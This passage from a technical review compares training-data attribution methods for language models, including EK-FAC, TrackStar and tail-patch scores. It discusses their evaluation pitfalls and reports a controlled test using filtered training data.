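The samples for facts differed because they included all the sentences relevant to each fact. These sentences were therefore about 29 times as common among the candidates as in the full corpus, and about 39 times as common for the model trained on Wikipedia. This made the task easier than searching the full corpus, so the results for facts are probably too optimistic.

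Truncating a document removes part of its score. In the language models covered here, each token's prediction depends only on earlier text, so cutting off the end removes the later tokens' contributions without changing the earlier ones. Cutting off the beginning is worse, because the remaining tokens lose their context and their gradients change. With normalisation, either cut also changes the length used as the divisor.

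Truncation may be especially harmful for fine-tuning data like that of Li and colleagues. If a program computes the loss only on the answer, truncating an example with a long prompt could remove the entire answer, and the example would then score zero for every query.

Some high scores come almost entirely from one or two tokens, and Grosse and colleagues flag very sparse patterns like these as possibly spurious. Distinguishing them from a match spread over a whole sentence requires a score for each token, not just the total. Normalisation may not remove them, because dividing the gradient by its norm leaves its direction unchanged. If one token dominates a sequence's gradient, that token still determines the score. A researcher who reads only the top few sequences should therefore check which tokens produced their scores before interpreting the text.

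### How well the substitutes for retraining work

To justify measuring agreement with EK-FAC instead of retraining, Heo and colleagues use results from GPT-2, where they could do both. Across compression methods and index sizes, agreement with EK-FAC on the top 20 sequences had a rank correlation of 0.95 with LDS, while agreement on the whole ranking had a correlation of 0.84. Of the methods they tested that work at a larger scale, EK-FAC also predicted retraining best.

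This is good evidence that agreement with EK-FAC can distinguish a good compression method from a poor one, at least on GPT-2. It is weaker evidence about small differences between methods, because the comparison included index sizes from 12 to 1,536 kilobytes per sequence. A larger index generally improves both measures, which by itself produces a high correlation. Agreement with EK-FAC also can't show that a method is more accurate than EK-FAC, since any difference from EK-FAC counts as an error.

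Two ways of computing the same formula can also produce quite different rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of computing K-FAC and EK-FAC scores, using 16 pairs of queries and 500,000 candidate sentences for each grammatical pattern. K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher when everything else was the same. But rankings from query batching with rank-32 query gradients correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings from the versions that used random projection.

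These correlations can't be compared directly with the much higher 0.96 in Ruis and colleagues' test, because each score here is the difference between a sentence's influence on two nearly identical queries, and subtracting two similar numbers magnifies errors. They also cover only the sentences that contain the pattern, which may be hard to tell apart. The correlations don't show which method is less accurate. The other versions agree with one another partly because they all use projection, so the disagreement may come from projection as much as from the rank-32 approximation. Despite the different rankings, the share of top-ten sentences containing the pattern was at most six percentage points lower with query batching than with the best alternative.

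The main argument for the tail-patch score is that it tests the full-sized model when retraining is impractical. The comparison between methods also seems stable. On the Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar beat text search whether they used the top one, three, five or ten results, and with all three wordings of the queries.

The size of the tail-patch score is harder to interpret because it depends on how many facts the model already gets right. TrackStar's results raised the answer's probability by 0.69 percentage points for facts the model got right and by 1.42 for those it got wrong. A model that gets more facts right could therefore have a lower score even if the attribution method were equally accurate.

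Li and colleagues rely on tail-patch scores for the models they can't retrain, so they compare tail-patch scores with LDS. Their main results show where the two agree. The table gives the LDS on GPT-2 and the tail-patch score on OLMo-3-7B for three methods. The first method compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients.

| Method | LDS, GPT-2 | Tail-patch score, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
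| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.144% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.411% |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 0.546% |

Both measures rank the methods in the same order, but leaving out curvature lowers LoGra's LDS by more than 80% and its tail-patch score by only a quarter. Part of the difference may come from the models, but the tail-patch test also favours scores without a curvature matrix, because the effect of a tail-patch step is close to a gradient dot product. A researcher who chose a method by tail-patch score alone could easily decide that curvature isn't worth computing, even when it matters a great deal for predicting the results of retraining.

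Checking whether the top results state a fact is the easiest test to understand, but the score depends on the model as well as the attribution method. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and over training, even though the method stayed the same. They suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. If so, the method may get a low MRR on a weak model even when it correctly finds the text that influenced that model.

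### A controlled test with filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their November 2026 evaluation to separate these possibilities. They first established that a model had learned something from a known group of sentences, then tested whether influence scores could find that group. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
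2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, with the same starting weights, on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank the training sentences by how much more they influence the correct version of a query than an incorrect one, and count how many of the top ten contain the pattern or fact.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture, had 125 or 356 million parameters, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, the queries were minimal pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Filtering usually had a clear effect. Removing sentences with reflexive pronouns from the training data lowered the largest model's accuracy on such pairs from 75% to 50%, the level of random guessing.

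The study compared TrackStar and K-FAC with gradient similarity, which uses no curvature matrix. All three used 64 × 64 projection and unit normalisation, so the results do not apply directly to full-sized, unnormalised EK-FAC scores. For the largest model, the table gives the percentage of top-ten sentences that contained the pattern.

| Pattern | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
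|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words that need a negative or similar context ("anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("few") | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

The three methods gave largely similar overall results. In most combinations of method, pattern and model, sentences containing the pattern had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus. The top-ranked sentences differed much more between methods. K-FAC was best for all four patterns, while TrackStar was slightly better for facts. For word order in questions, gradient similarity found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as consistently the weakest method.

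The paper concludes that K-FAC is the most consistent of the three. Many of the top-ranked sentences that don't contain the pattern still provide indirect evidence for it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" links "boy" with a masculine pronoun, so it could help a model choose "himself".

The share of relevant sentences was generally higher for queries that the model had learned from the filtered data than for other queries, which suggests that the scores reflect learning and not just similar wording. But wording also affects the scores. Of the sentences with a reflexive pronoun that K-FAC found, 96% contained the same pronoun as the query. BM25, which doesn't use the model, found relevant sentences 100% of the time for this pattern. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse in every other case.

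The percentages also depend on how the researchers decide that a model has learned a query. When they adjusted each sentence's probability for its length, K-FAC's result for reflexive pronouns rose from 30.3% to 46.2%. Its result for words like "anymore" fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, but only eight of those queries were left. The order of the methods did not change. Labelling errors add more uncertainty. In a manual check of 100 sentences, only 62% of those that the filter had marked as containing the question pattern did contain it.

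Influence scores did worst on facts. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names in the fact, and the best result for the model trained on Wikipedia was 26%. With K-FAC on that model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the names. The test counts these sentences as misses, which may be too strict. For names that were not too common, the researchers also removed sentences that mention only one name before training the second model, and those sentences may have helped the first model learn the fact.

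The test also supplies an incorrect version of each query, which a researcher often lacks. Step 4 compares it with the correct version. Ranking sentences by their influence on the correct version alone worked almost as well for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but much less well for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore". The top of the ranking may therefore contain fewer relevant sentences than these percentages suggest when a completion has no obvious incorrect counterpart.
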